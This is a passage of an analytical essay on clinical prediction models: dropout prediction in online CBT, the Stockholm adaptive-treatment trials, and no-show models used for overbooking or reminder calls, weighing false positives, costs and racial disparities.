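The rule's sensitivity is 34% and its positive predictive value is 12%, which is better than the 6.9% expected from picking clients at random. But a therapist who phoned every client the rule flagged would make seven or eight needless calls for each client who was about to leave, and two-thirds of the early dropouts would get no call.

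The completion model was more useful for clients with the most extreme scores. Among the tenth of clients with the lowest predicted chance of finishing, 61.8% did not finish, compared with 37.6% of all clients. But that tenth included only 16% of those who did not finish.

### Is the rule better than calling everyone?

A flag is only worth having if acting on it beats the policies that need no model. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, make this comparison with a measure called net benefit:

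net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × p/(1 − p)

TP is the number of true positives (people correctly flagged), FP is the number of false positives, n is everyone the model scored, and p is the threshold. The last term converts false positives into the same units as true positives. If the service sets the threshold by the earlier formula, F / (F + M), then p/(1 − p) equals F/M, the harm from a false positive divided by the harm from a false negative. At a threshold of 10%, this ratio is 1/9, so nine needless contacts cancel out one useful contact.

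Contacting nobody has a net benefit of 0. Contacting everyone reaches all 176 early dropouts but also 2,371 people who would have carried on anyway. At a threshold of 10%, the two active policies compare as follows:

- Flagging the riskiest fifth: 60/2,547 − (449/2,547) × 1/9 = 0.004
- Contacting everyone: 176/2,547 − (2,371/2,547) × 1/9 = −0.034

The rule does slightly better here. A net benefit of 0.004 is equivalent to finding four early dropouts per 1,000 clients without any needless contacts. The table gives the same calculation per 1,000 clients at other thresholds.

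| Threshold | Needless contacts worth making to reach one early dropout | Flag the riskiest fifth | Contact everyone | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 32 | 18 | 40 | Contact everyone |
| 6% | 16 | 12 | 10 | Flag the riskiest fifth |
| 8% | 11.5 | 8 | −12 | Flag the riskiest fifth |
| 10% | 9 | 4 | −34 | Flag the riskiest fifth |
| 15% | 5.7 | −8 | −95 | Contact nobody |

The rule is the best of the three policies only at thresholds between about 5.7% and 11.8%. Contacting the flagged group means 449 needless contacts and 60 useful ones, or about 7.5 to one, so if reaching an early dropout is worth fewer than 7.5 needless contacts, the service should contact nobody. The unflagged group contains 1,922 people who carry on and 116 who drop out early, or about 16.6 to one, so if reaching an early dropout is worth more than 16.6 needless contacts, the service should contact everyone.

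Even at the best point in this range, the rule's advantage over the next-best policy is only about ten early dropouts per 1,000 clients. The range's limits are also uncertain, and sampling error alone could put the upper limit anywhere from about 9% to 15%.

The answer depends on what the contact costs. An automatic message is cheap enough to send to everyone, as it was for eBridge. A phone call from a therapist might fall within the range where using the rule is best. If the service instead used the flag to refuse people a place, and wrongly refusing someone were as bad as wasting a place on someone who leaves early, the threshold would be 50%. The rule's net benefit would then be −0.15, so flagging nobody would be much better.

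Vickers and colleagues point out that the threshold also depends on how well the intervention works. If a call rarely changes anyone's mind, reaching an early dropout is worth less and justifies fewer needless calls.

### Who gets flagged

Sapkota and colleagues report odds ratios from models they refitted to the data from all years combined. An odds ratio of 0.62 means the odds are 38% lower than in the comparison group, with the other answers held equal.

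| Answer | Odds ratio for completion | Odds ratio for early dropout |
|---|---|---|
| Each extra year of age | 1.03 | 0.97 |
| University degree, against high school or less | 1.32 | 0.69 |
| Indigenous, against White | 0.62 | 1.70 |
| Other ethnicity, against White | 0.76 | 1.53 |
| Depression score of 10 or more | 0.72 | 1.18 (not significant) |
| Anxiety score of 10 or more | 1.09 (not significant) | 1.04 (not significant) |

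The odds of finishing the course were about 2.3 times as high for a 55-year-old client as for a 25-year-old. Before any adjustment, 66% of White clients, 58% of clients in the "other" group and 52% of Indigenous clients finished.

Depression predicted completion about as strongly as having a degree did. It didn't clearly predict early dropout, and anxiety predicted neither outcome. These weak results may be partly because everyone on the course had symptoms and the clinicians had already referred the most acute cases elsewhere, which left less variation to learn from. The models also reduced each symptom score to a yes or no, so they treated a client who scored 10 for depression the same as one who scored 27.

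Age, education and ethnicity are probably proxies for things the questionnaire didn't measure. A course of written lessons and homework may suit people who have spent years at university, and younger adults may have less settled lives. Sapkota and colleagues suggest that the ethnic differences may reflect barriers in the service or in people's circumstances.

Some support for that view comes from Australia. *From Digital Mental Health to Digital Social and Emotional Wellbeing* describes Indigenous advisory groups that reviewed online therapy in 2014. They thought all existing programmes were made for White Australians and saw this as a major barrier to Indigenous people using them. One member said of the people in a programme that "they didn't look like people I could relate to." The groups were not discussing the Saskatchewan course, but their comments show how a low completion rate can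 reflect the programme as much as the person.

These odds ratios can determine whether a client near the threshold gets a call. If a White client has a 6% risk of early dropout, an odds ratio of 1.70 gives an otherwise identical Indigenous client a risk of about 10%. A service that phoned everyone above 8% would call only the Indigenous client.

If flagged clients get a friendly call, Indigenous clients will get more support. Some may welcome the call, but others may feel watched, and it won't change lessons that don't feel relevant to them. Sapkota and colleagues warn that using ethnicity alone to decide who gets extra monitoring or support could reinforce inequities. The harm is clearer if flagged clients lose their place. Nearly nine in ten of them would have gone past the first lesson, and Indigenous clients would be turned away more often than White clients with otherwise identical answers.

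The estimates for Indigenous clients are also less certain than the others. There were only 521 Indigenous clients in eleven years, and their odds ratio for early dropout changed more between 2020–2021 and 2022–2024 than most others did.

Intake answers also did little to predict when a person would stop. In a further analysis with three groups, no answer significantly distinguished clients who left after at most one lesson from those who left after two to four. The early-dropout model seems mostly to identify people who are less likely to finish, regardless of when they leave.

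### Why people stop

Sapkota and colleagues did not record why clients stopped. For *Dropout From an Internet-Delivered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Intervention for Adults With Depression* (2021), Lawler, Earley and colleagues interviewed people who had left an online course. Five of 15 said they had already got what they needed. Eight gave negative reasons, such as obstacles in their lives or a feeling that the treatment did not suit them.

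The share who stopped because they had improved enough was smaller in a German trial of an online insomnia course, at about 8% to 10% of those who gave reasons. Simon, Steinmetz and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring dropout in internet-delivered cognitive behavioral therapy for insomnia*, classed 103 of 233 patients as dropouts because they had not completed at least seven of the eight modules within twelve weeks. The most common reason in their dropout survey was too many distractions in daily life (65%), followed by difficulty restarting after a break (46%) and a feeling that the course did not help with sleep (44%). Only 38 of the 103 answered that survey, and people who had lost interest completely were probably the least likely to reply.

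A correct prediction can therefore still raise a needless alarm. If one in ten of the 60 early dropouts in the Saskatchewan flagged group had improved enough to stop treatment, only 54 of the 509 calls could help, and the highest threshold at which the rule is worth using would fall from 11.8% to 10.6%. If one in three had, it would fall to about 8%.

The problem is probably smaller for early dropout than for completion, because few people recover after one lesson. Koelen, de Koning and colleagues (2025), in *Dropout and completion in iCBT for university students*, interviewed 32 students in Amsterdam. Three of the 12 who left midway mentioned feeling better, but none of the nine who left early did. Eight of those nine had doubted from the start that the course would work for them, and the Saskatchewan models didn't include a question about such doubts.

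Others labelled as dropouts are just slow. In the German trial, 130 patients met the twelve-week standard but 144 eventually finished all eight modules, so at least 14 of the "dropouts" completed the course.

### Waiting for the first weeks of activity

Sapkota and colleagues suggest that what clients do in their first days, such as logging in or replying to a therapist, may predict early dropout better than intake answers do. Simon and colleagues found support for this in the German insomnia trial. None of their intake measures predicted dropout, including age, education and the severity of insomnia, depression and anxiety, but two measures of early activity did. The odds of dropping out were 16% higher for each extra day a patient took to complete the first module, and 27% lower for each sleep-diary entry in the first week. However, the researchers tested each predictor separately and did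 not check their results on new patients.

*Predictors of Dropout in a Digital Intervention* (Moshe, Terhorst and colleagues, 2022) studied 253 German patients with chronic back pain and depressive symptoms. Intake answers alone predicted dropout with an AUC of 0.70, compared with 0.61 for activity during the first module and 0.72 for the two together. Low education predicted dropout, as in Saskatchewan, but depression severity did not.

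The largest of these studies, *Dataset size versus homogeneity* (Zantvoort, Hentati Isacsson and colleagues, 2024), used records of 6,418 patients with depression, social anxiety or panic disorder at an internet clinic in Stockholm. The researchers predicted dropout after four weeks of a twelve-week treatment, because an earlier trial had found that extra support from that point helped patients at risk. They defined dropout to capture people who left too early to benefit enough. Their inputs included symptom scores, log-ins, time spent, and the length of messages and homework.

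The Stockholm researchers measured success by balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, on which guessing scores 50%. Their best models reached 74% for social anxiety and 69% for depression on patients held back for testing. The Saskatchewan early-dropout rule works out to about 57%. Some of the Stockholm models were trained on only 98 patients, and one of these scored 14 points higher in training than on new patients. That gap is a reason to be cautious about the two German studies, which had about 250 patients each.

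The Stockholm patients fell into three groups by activity, and 65% of the least active group dropped out, compared with 25% of the most active. Yet 34% of the least active patients improved enough for the researchers to count their treatment as a success.

Data on early activity also takes time to collect. A model that waits four weeks cannot help someone who leaves after the first lesson, and these are the people the Saskatchewan early-dropout model was meant to find. A service could instead message any client who has not opened the second lesson after, say, ten days, which requires no model and no information about ethnicity or education.

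### How far the results apply to students

Only 536 of the Saskatchewan clients (5.9%) were students, and the average client was 38. Students were less likely to finish the course (56%, against 65% of all clients), but once the researchers took age and the other answers into account, being a student made no significant difference. Students may have finished less often simply because they were younger.

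That does not make the model suitable for a university. Most students are within a few years of each other in age and have similar levels of education, so two of the model's best predictors would hardly distinguish between them, and its predictions would depend more on ethnicity.

Dropout rates can also be much higher. Koelen and colleagues' interviews came from a trial that offered an online course to 274 students, most of whom the university had recruited by email. In that trial, 28% of students left before finishing the first module and only 21% completed the course. But dropout depends on both recruitment and the programme. *Internet-Delivered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Postsecondary Students* (Peynenburg, Hadjistavropoulos and colleagues, 2022) tested a separate student course from the same Regina research group, and 277 of the 308 students in the trial started treatment.

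Nobody has tested whether the Saskatchewan rule has the same sensitivity and specificity among students as among adults. If it did, then at a base rate of 28%, about 41% of its flags would be correct instead of 12%. But contacting everyone would also become more attractive, because many more of the unflagged students would be about to leave. Contacting everyone would be better than using the rule whenever reaching one early dropout was worth more than about three needless contacts, compared with 16.6 in Saskatchewan.

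The Amsterdam trial also shows that offering contact to everyone can increase completion. The researchers randomly assigned students to either a coach who wrote personal feedback after each module or automatic messages. Of the students with a coach, 26.9% completed the course, compared with 15.5% of those without one.

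## The Stockholm trials: extra help for patients flagged as likely to fail

Sapkota and colleagues calculated which clients a dropout rule would have flagged, but no therapist acted on the flags. *Proof of Concept for an Adaptive Treatment Strategy to Prevent Failures* (Forsell, Jernelöv and colleagues, 2019) describes a trial in which a psychiatric clinic in Stockholm acted on its predictions. The patients were taking an online course in cognitive behavioural therapy for insomnia, and the clinic chose at random which flagged patients got extra help.

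Patients were flagged as likely to have their treatment fail. They rated their insomnia from 0 to 28, and the researchers counted the treatment as a failure if the score neither fell by at least 8 points nor ended below 8. This definition is based on benefit rather than engagement, so a false positive is a flagged patient who would have improved enough on the standard course.

### Sorting patients in week four

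The course lasted nine weeks. Its main techniques were sleep restriction, which limits time in bed to roughly the hours a person sleeps, and stimulus control, which rebuilds the link between bed and sleep. Therapists guided patients by text message for up to 15 minutes a week. The researchers made their predictions in week four because a patient on schedule should have started sleep restriction by then, and there were still five weeks left to help.

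The prediction came from a spreadsheet with 21 inputs, which Forsell, Jernelöv and colleagues (2022) describe in *Clinically sufficient classification accuracy and key predictors of treatment failure*. Twelve came from patient questionnaires, including symptoms of insomnia and depression, stress, and how credible patients found the treatment. The other nine were therapists' ratings. The researchers chose the inputs based partly on the results of three earlier trials and partly on clinical judgement.

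The spreadsheet first compared some of the patient's answers with cut-offs and coloured each green, yellow or red. Patients with only green answers and an insomnia score below 16 counted as not at risk, and patients with only red answers counted as at risk. Most patients had a mixture, so their therapists rated them on nine factors, such as whether they were keeping up, did their homework, or had complications in their lives. Whether they had started sleep restriction properly carried the most weight, three times as much as motivation. If the total was still borderline, the therapist and an insomnia specialist decided together.

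The algorithm flagged 102 of the 251 patients. It did not classify anyone who had already left, so the trial provides no evidence about very early dropouts.

### What the therapists changed

The researchers randomly assigned 51 of the flagged patients to an adapted course and 51 to continue as before. The adapted course began with a phone interview of about half an hour, in which the therapist asked what was making the treatment difficult. The therapist and patient then agreed on changes, such as support by phone, printed materials or more frequent reminders. Therapists could change the format and intensity of the treatment but could not add material on other problems, such as worry or relationships.

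Some patients found it confusing to calculate their new sleep times. In *Adaptive Treatment Strategies in Internet-delivered Cognitive Behavior Therapy*, a doctoral thesis on this and related studies, Forsell (2020) suggests building that calculation into the programme. That would help every patient who struggles with it, whether or not they were flagged.

### How many treatments failed

The thesis and the 2022 analysis give the failure counts for the two groups on the standard course. The count for the adapted group follows from its published failure rate of 37%. Three flagged patients had no final score.

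| Group | Patients with a final score | Failures | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not flagged, standard course | 149 | 34 | 23% |
| Flagged, standard course | 50 | 32 | 64% |
| Flagged, adapted course | 49 | 18 | 37% |

The odds of failure were 18 to 31 with the adapted course and 32 to 18 without it, an odds ratio of 0.33. The risk of failure fell proportionally less, from 64% to 37%. This is a drop of about 27 percentage points, but because the groups were small, the true drop could be anywhere from about 8 to 46 points.

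Flagged patients who got extra help were not significantly more likely to fail than unflagged patients, but fewer of them reached remission, meaning a final score below 8. Extra help also did not significantly increase remission among the flagged patients. They had started with worse insomnia (an average score of about 19, against 17 for unflagged patients), so they had to improve more to reach remission. Extra help did produce larger improvements, with 24 patients on the adapted course at least halving their scores, compared with 13 on the standard course.

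The trial excluded patients with depression and did not follow anyone after the course ended. Patients rated their own sleep without knowing that they had been flagged, but those who got the extra phone call would have noticed it, and some may have rated their sleep more favorably as a result. The therapists knew who was flagged, so they may have tried harder with some patients or given up on others.

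### What the untreated group reveals

When a service gives extra help to every patient it flags, nobody can tell which of them would have done well without it. But 50 flagged patients took the standard course, and 18 of them did well, so about 36% of the flags were false positives, though the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly a quarter to a half.

This is far better than the Saskatchewan rule, which needlessly flagged about 7.5 people for each early dropout it found. In Stockholm there was a little more than one needless flag for every two correct ones. Part of the difference is due to the base rate, since about 39% of all the Stockholm patients would have failed on the standard course, whereas only 7% of the later Saskatchewan clients dropped out early.

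After week four, flagged patients who received no extra help improved at a rate that did not differ significantly from that of unflagged patients. They ended up worse mainly because they had started with more severe insomnia and improved less in the first three weeks. The algorithm seems to have identified patients who were already behind more than it predicted who would later stop improving.

### What the false positives cost

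Therapists spent an average of 179.6 minutes per patient on the adapted course and 110.9 on the standard course. The researchers put the difference at about 14 minutes for each remaining week. But the standard-course average includes unflagged patients, who got about 24 minutes more than flagged patients on the same course because they completed more lessons and so received more feedback. The flagged patients on the standard course must have had about 93 minutes each. The extra help therefore took about 87 minutes per patient, or 17 minutes a week.

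The table applies these figures to 100 flagged patients who all get extra help, assuming that each patient takes the same extra time and that the help never turns a success into a failure.

| Result for the patient | Patients | Extra therapist time |
|---|---|---|
| Would have done well anyway (false positives) | 36 | 52 hours |
| Avoids failure because of the extra help | 27 | 40 hours |
| Fails despite the extra help | 37 | 53 hours |

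The clinic would spend about 145 hours to avoid 27 failures, or a little over five hours for each. Because the size of the effect is uncertain, the true figure could be anywhere from about 3 to 17 hours. A perfect algorithm, with no false positives, would reduce it to about three and a half hours per failure avoided. The clinic could save as much time by finding out early which patients the extra help does not work for, since they take up as much time as the false positives.

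These hours exclude the time therapists spent rating all the patients, posting materials and making calls that nobody answered. But the time spent on false positives was not all wasted, because some of those patients may have improved more than they would have without the extra help.

Giving extra help to everyone would also reach the 34 unflagged patients who failed, but the trial did not test this. *Scheduled telephone support in internet-delivered cognitive behavioral therapy for depression* (Pihlaja, Lipsanen and colleagues, 2026) provides some indirect evidence from Finland. The researchers randomly assigned 101 patients in routine online therapy to have scheduled phone calls or not. The calls helped more patients complete the therapy but did not improve their symptoms. In the group's earlier trial, with patients at risk of dropping out, the calls had improved symptoms too. This difference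 fits the idea that extra help does most for people who are struggling, though it comes from comparing two separate trials.

Forsell can hardly imagine a downside for a patient who gets extra help by mistake, and thinks the main limit on offering it is therapists' time. He also warns that accuracy good enough for offering help does not justify denying treatment. If the clinic had used the same flag to end treatment in week four, 36 of every 100 people it turned away would have got better by staying.

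### What the patients were not told

The patients had consented in writing to the study and knew they would fill in an extra questionnaire in week four. The clinic did not tell them that it would use their answers to predict whether treatment would fail, or that it would then choose at random which flagged patients got more help.

Forsell calls it ethically problematic to identify patients who will probably do badly and then do nothing for half of them. He defends the trial by arguing that nobody knew whether the algorithm was right or the extra help would work, and that only an experiment could answer this. The patients also lost nothing they would otherwise have had, and the treatment was largely unavailable in Sweden when the trial began.

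The uncertainty is the best of these arguments, because nobody had tested the algorithm on other patients beforehand, and a similar attempt in the Calm Thinking trial to flag people at risk of dropping out did no better than chance. The shortage of treatment is a good reason to run a trial that offers it, but it doesn't affect what the clinic should tell the people who join.

Keeping the classification secret did have a scientific purpose. Patients were rating their own sleep, and someone who learns that a computer expects them to fail may lose heart and make the prediction come true. The researchers could still have told everyone at the start that the clinic would use their answers to look for patients who might need more help, and that only some of those patients would get it. People could then have refused, and those who took part would not have been told whether they were flagged. But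 patients who got a phone call might have guessed that they had been.

### Therapists' own predictions

Forsell tested whether therapists could already tell which patients were going to fail, which would make an algorithm unnecessary. Fourteen therapists at the same clinic made predictions for 897 patients in the fourth week of 12-week online courses for depression, social anxiety or panic disorder. Their balanced accuracy ranged from 53% to 73%, depending on the disorder and the outcome, compared with 66% to 81% for simple statistical models that used only symptom scores.

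The therapists generally predicted good outcomes about twice as often as good outcomes occurred, and they never correctly predicted that a patient would get worse. They were no more accurate when they felt confident.

The therapists were at some disadvantage because they were judging patients whom the clinic had already assessed as suitable for the course. A therapist who expects treatment to fail may also prevent the failure or refer the patient elsewhere, so that a correct prediction looks wrong or disappears from the data.

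The insomnia algorithm had a balanced accuracy of 67% in an analysis that left out the half of the flagged patients who got extra help. If, without that help, they would have failed at the same rate as the other flagged patients, the figure for the whole group would be about 71%. Neither number is directly comparable with the therapists' results, because the patients had different conditions and the therapists predicted improvement and recovery separately instead of failure.

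Therapists' observations can still improve a prediction. When Forsell and colleagues refitted the insomnia data in 2022, the nine therapist ratings explained 16% of the variation in failure, patients' answers explained 47%, and the two together explained 56%. Some of the gain from 47% to 56% may come from fitting chance patterns, because the combined model used 21 inputs to explain only 66 failures.

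### Predicting at intake or during treatment

In the insomnia trial, patients' ratings during treatment predicted failure better than the questionnaires they filled in beforehand. Of those questionnaires, only the one on general distress correlated significantly with failure. All of the patient ratings from the first three weeks did, and the strongest correlation was for the rating of how credible the patient found the treatment. This is partly unsurprising because, as Forsell notes, an early symptom score is an earlier measurement of the final outcome.

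Kravchenko (2026), in *Prediction of Clinically Meaningful Improvement After Internet-Delivered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy*, shows how well information from before treatment can predict improvement. The study used the records of 1,790 patients whom the same clinic had treated for depression, panic disorder or social anxiety, and it tested the models on the 356 most recent. A higher score meant a better chance of improvement.

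| Information used | AUC on the most recent patients |
|---|---|
| Genetic data | 0.512 |
| Diagnosis only | 0.625 |
| Patients' own answers at screening | 0.695 |
| Screening information and national registers | 0.749 |

Diagnosis alone helps predict who will improve, since 81% of patients with panic disorder improved, compared with 52% of those with social anxiety. The best model also used Swedish registers of past diagnoses, prescriptions, income and unemployment. It predicted outcomes only modestly better than patients' own answers did, and part of that gain may be due to its more elaborate algorithm. Using the registers also required patients to give up much more privacy. The models' predictions for the most recent patients were too optimistic, as were those of the Saskatchewan completion model.

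Kravchenko notes that models using data collected during treatment at this clinic have been substantially more accurate. Forsell analysed the weekly symptom scores of 4,310 patients in the three 12-week courses. The models' balanced accuracy was between 63% and 70% in the fourth week and between 72% and 75% after six weeks, but by then half of the course was over.

An intake prediction could spare a patient weeks of a treatment that was not going to work, for example by sending them straight to a face-to-face therapist. But Kravchenko's models predict only how patients will do on the online course, not whether they would do better with something else. A false alarm at intake could keep a patient from a treatment that would have worked, whereas a false alarm in week four of the insomnia course took about an hour and a half of the clinic's time.

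### The machine-learning trial

The insomnia algorithm took up therapists' time because it needed their ratings. The clinic has since built a tool that does not need these ratings. Bjurner, Hentati Isacsson and colleagues (2025), in *Study protocol for a triple-blind randomised controlled trial*, describe a test of the tool with 401 patients on the three courses for depression, social anxiety and panic disorder.

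The tool uses a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. It was trained on data from more than 6,000 past patients and makes a prediction for each current patient every night. Its inputs include weekly symptom scores, answers about sleep and suicidal thoughts, the number and length of messages, the time of day a patient logs in, and how many milliseconds the patient takes to fill in a questionnaire. On past patients, this type of model had a balanced accuracy of about 74%.

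Therapists see the prediction as a colour, and the manual tells them what to do about it:

| Colour | Meaning | What the therapist does |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Likely to succeed | Spends about 10 minutes a week, less than usual |
| Yellow | Too uncertain to call | Spends the usual 15 minutes a week |
| Light red | Likely to fail | Sends a questionnaire about problems and makes small changes |
| Dark red | Very likely to fail | Phones as soon as possible and makes larger changes |

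Every patient is yellow for the first two weeks. The researchers estimated that 88% would still be yellow in the third week and none by the seventh, so some patients get a clear prediction much later than others. Therapists can override the colour if they think a patient does not need the changes.

The rule for green patients makes false negatives worse than they were in the insomnia trial. An unflagged patient who was going to fail still got the standard course in that trial, but here the same patient gets a third less of the therapist's time than usual. Bjurner and colleagues set the tool to show about as many greens as reds, and about half of these courses fail. If the tool stays 74% accurate on new patients, about 13 in every 100 will be marked green by mistake and get less help. The researchers plan to check whether the tool harms patients who are not at risk.

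The researchers randomly assigned both patients and therapists to work with or without the tool. They can still calculate which patients in the group without it would have been flagged, so they can measure false positives as in the insomnia trial. They count a patient as at risk if the colour was ever red, even if it was red only briefly and the patient then recovered, which could increase the number of false positives.

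This trial withheld information from more people than the insomnia trial did. The consent information described it in very general terms, as a comparison of two slightly different ways of structuring treatment and supervising therapists. When therapists phoned a dark red patient, they presented the call as a routine check-up. The researchers also falsely told the therapists without the tool that they were testing new routines and closer supervision, so that being in the control group would not discourage them.

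The researchers had finished recruiting by the time the protocol came out in March 2025, but no results appear to have been published by early December 2026. A finding of no benefit may be hard to interpret, because Bjurner and colleagues planned the trial to detect an effect of 0.5 standard deviations. A later review of similar tools in psychotherapy found an average effect of 0.36, which a trial of this size could easily miss.

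## Missed-appointment models: when a flag costs the patient a slot

False positives at the Stockholm clinic took up therapists' time. When a clinic predicts missed appointments, they can affect patients instead. The model flags likely no-shows, people who miss an appointment without cancelling it, and the clinic can give someone else the same slot. A false positive is a flagged patient who turns up, and that patient may find the slot double-booked.

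Patients miss an average of about 23% of appointments worldwide, according to Flagel's *Prediction without intervention* (2026). The British National Health Service (NHS) had almost 5.7 million outpatient no-shows in 2019/20, and *Predictive model-based interventions to reduce outpatient no-shows*, by Oikonomidi, Norman and colleagues, cites an estimated cost of up to £750 million a year.

Most no-show models learn from records the clinic already holds, such as past attendance, age, insurance and distance from the clinic, and seldom from answers about symptoms. People tend to miss more appointments if they have missed them before or booked a long time ahead. Many American hospitals get their model from Epic, whose software holds the health records of more than 45% of the US population.

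### A double-booked morning

Clinics double-book because some patients miss their appointments. The usual method is predictive overbooking, in which a model estimates each patient's risk of a no-show and a second program arranges the session. The second program searches for the schedule with the lowest "schedule cost", a weighted sum of patients' waiting time, staff's idle time and overtime (Shanklin, Samorani and colleagues, 2022, *Ethical Redress of Racial Inequities in AI*).

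Suppose a psychiatric nurse has four half-hour slots between 9:00 and 11:00, and five patients need one. The model gives Ana, Ben and Carl a 10% risk of missing their appointment, and Dina and Ed a 50% risk. The clinic books Ana at 9:00, Ben at 9:30, Carl at 10:00, and both Dina and Ed at 10:30. If Dina's and Ed's absences are unrelated, the last slot can go three ways:

| Who comes at 10:30 | Chance | Result |
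|---|---|---|
| Neither | 25% | The nurse is idle for half an hour |
| One of them | 50% | The nurse sees that patient on time |
| Both | 25% | One patient waits half an hour, and the clinic closes at 11:30 |

If the clinic had given the slot to Dina alone, there would have been a 50% chance of it going unused, and Ed would have had to wait for another day. Double-booking halves the chance that the slot goes unused and doubles the average number of patients the nurse sees in it.

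Only patients who turn up can lose out. When Dina comes, there is a 50% chance that Ed comes too, and then an even chance that the nurse sees him first. Dina therefore has a one-in-four chance of waiting half an hour, or 7.5 minutes on average, while Ana, Ben and Carl never wait. If Dina and Ed both come, both flags were false positives. The nurse could instead split one slot and give each of them 15 minutes, but a therapy session is hard to halve, so a therapist might have to send one of them home.

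Double-booking Dina and Ed makes sense because if the clinic double-booked Ana and Ben instead, both would come 81% of the time. For similar reasons, programs of this kind tend to put high-risk patients in the slot after a double-booked one, where they may have to wait if the earlier appointments run late.

The calculation depends on accurate risk predictions. Agovi, Serdarevic and colleagues (2025), in *External Validation of an EHR-Based Model for Risk of Patient No-Show*, tested the first version of Epic's model on 92,457 patients at 12 community clinics in north Texas. The model predicted the overall no-show rate of 23% almost exactly, but its AUC was only 0.58, and its individual predictions were much too extreme (a calibration slope of 0.41). On those figures, patients with a predicted risk of 50% would have missed only about a third of their appointments. At that rate, Dina and Ed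 would both turn up about 45% of the time instead of 25%, and Dina's average wait would rise to 10 minutes.

### Who gets the double-booked slot

If one racial group misses more appointments than another, predictive overbooking will give its members more of the overbooked slots. Samorani, Harris and colleagues (2019), in *Overbooked and Overlooked*, studied this at a large American specialty clinic where Black patients had a higher no-show rate than other patients. They found that standard predictive overbooking made Black patients wait about 30% longer than non-Black patients.

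Shanklin and colleagues, three of whom worked on the original study, trace the higher no-show rate largely to poverty, which is more common among Black Americans. Accurate predictions can still produce the gap, because it arises when the second program turns risks into appointment times. A Black patient who always comes may also get a worse slot because the model associates their postcode or job status with missed appointments.

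A 30% difference may be only a few minutes. If other patients waited an average of 10 minutes, Black patients would have waited 13. But the average combines many people who wait very little with a few who, like Dina, wait half an hour.

The researchers tested several ways to close the gap, using simulated data and the clinic's records. Shanklin and colleagues report the results and measure the loss in schedule quality against standard predictive overbooking.

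| Method | Extra wait for Black patients | Loss in schedule quality |
|---|---|---|
| Standard predictive overbooking | About 30% | None |
| Assume that everyone has the same risk | None | 14% |
| Remove social and economic data from the model | 10% | 4% |
| Shorten the wait of the individuals expected to wait longest | 8% | 4% |
| Shorten the wait of the racial group expected to wait longest | No significant difference | 1% |

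Removing data such as postcode, marital status and employment made the predictions worse without closing the gap, because the model still used patients' past no-shows, which also differ by race.

The last method leaves the predictions alone and changes what the second program minimises. The standard program minimises the waiting time of all patients together, so it can improve its score by moving waits onto the people least likely to come. The new one counts only the waiting time of the group that is worse off. Once the two groups are level, making either wait longer can't improve the score. The change probably worsens the overall schedule so little because both groups include high-risk patients, and the program can still double-book them as long as it draws on both groups.

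This method equalises only group averages, so a flagged patient of any race who turns up still waits longer than an unflagged one. It also requires the clinic to use patients' race when arranging the schedule, which some clinics may be unwilling to do.

The waits may also affect later attendance. Shanklin and colleagues warn that patients who have bad experiences may see less reason to seek care. If a long wait makes Dina less likely to return, any appointment she then misses will raise her score and make her more likely to be double-booked again.

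### A hospital that refused to double-book

Sara Murray, Robert Wachter and Russell Cucina, physicians at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), examined Epic's model when their hospital system was considering using it to overbook appointments. They published their critique on the *Health Affairs* blog in January 2020. The hospitals had a strong financial motive to overbook because they were losing about a quarter of a million appointment slots a year, according to *Root of Some Health Disparities May be Buried in Technology* (Mace, 2021).

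Epic's model used patients' ethnicity, religion, body mass index and financial class. The UCSF team built a version without these, using only details of the appointment and the patient's past no-shows, and Murray said it performed about as well as Epic's.

The team still decided against overbooking, for reasons described in Becker's Hospital Review's *AI tools built into EHRs present potential biases to vulnerable patient populations*. Someone may have missed earlier appointments because they could not get time off work, and a patient with obesity who has trouble moving around may arrive on time to find the slot double-booked. Murray and her colleagues called overbooking "ethically problematic" because it could take resources away from vulnerable patients.

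Samorani and colleagues would change the schedule so that waits are shared fairly between groups. The UCSF team would not use the score against a patient at all, because it considers it wrong to give someone worse service on the basis of a prediction. The UCSF argument is stronger when the prediction is poor, as it was in Texas.

UCSF instead used the score to offer help, such as reminders and paid rides. No-shows in 12 clinics fell by an average of 9% from the year before, but there was no control group, so other changes may explain some of the fall. Murray later said Epic had improved its model.

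### The same score, used for a phone call

A randomised trial at MetroHealth, a public hospital system in Cleveland, gives better evidence on calls (Tarabichi, Higginbotham and colleagues, *Reducing Disparities in No Show Rates Using Predictive Model-Driven Live Appointment Reminders*, 2023). The hospital built a model with Epic's software and trained it on local data, reaching an AUC of 0.80. Between January and September 2022, the hospital flagged adults with at least a 15% risk of missing an internal-medicine appointment and randomly chose which of them a scheduler would call, in addition to the usual automated reminders. Schedulers could offer transport or a remote appointment to patients who said they had difficulty coming, according to Case Western Reserve University's *Case Western Reserve, MetroHealth researchers use AI to improve access to clinics* (2023).

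| Flagged patients | No-show rate with call | No-show rate without call |
|---|---|---|
| All | 33% | 36% |
| Black patients | 36% | 42% |

The calls prevented about one no-show for every 33 flagged patients and one for every 17 flagged Black patients, so the racial gap narrowed even though the model did not use race. Tarabichi thinks this is partly because automated reminders often fail to reach people without reliable internet access, and he says minority patients were more likely to pick up the phone.

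Only 36% of the flagged patients who received no call missed their appointment, so about 64% of the flags were false positives. Here, a false positive led only to a needless call. If the clinic had booked two such patients into the same slot, both could have turned up as often as four times in ten.

The same model error can also affect a racial group differently depending on how a clinic uses the predictions. In Texas, Epic's model predicted about 14% fewer no-shows among Black patients than occurred. If a clinic used these predictions to decide whom to double-book, the error would spare some Black patients a worse slot, but if it used them to decide whom to call with a reminder, some Black patients would not get a call. MetroHealth checked its model's calibration among Black and white patients before it started.

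Other trials have found larger effects. In the three trials of calls to flagged patients that Oikonomidi and colleagues reviewed, the median fall in no-shows was 39%. But the largest trial suggests that calls do not increase attendance, probably because some patients who would otherwise have missed the appointment without notice cancel instead. An early cancellation frees the slot for someone else, but the patient still goes without care.

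Extra help may not benefit every group of patients either. In another trial, a trained patient navigator phoned cancer patients at high risk of missing an appointment and helped them with obstacles to attending. No-shows fell by 45% overall, but the effect was significant only among English speakers, and not among Hispanic or Asian patients.

None of the trials compared calling flagged patients with calling everyone. A clinic with too few staff to phone everyone has a reason to use a score, as MetroHealth did.

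### The case for overbooking

A third of the flagged patients in the MetroHealth group that got reminder calls still missed their appointment. Other patients could have used those slots, and *Patient No-Show Prediction*, a review of no-show models, notes that unused slots lengthen other patients' waits.

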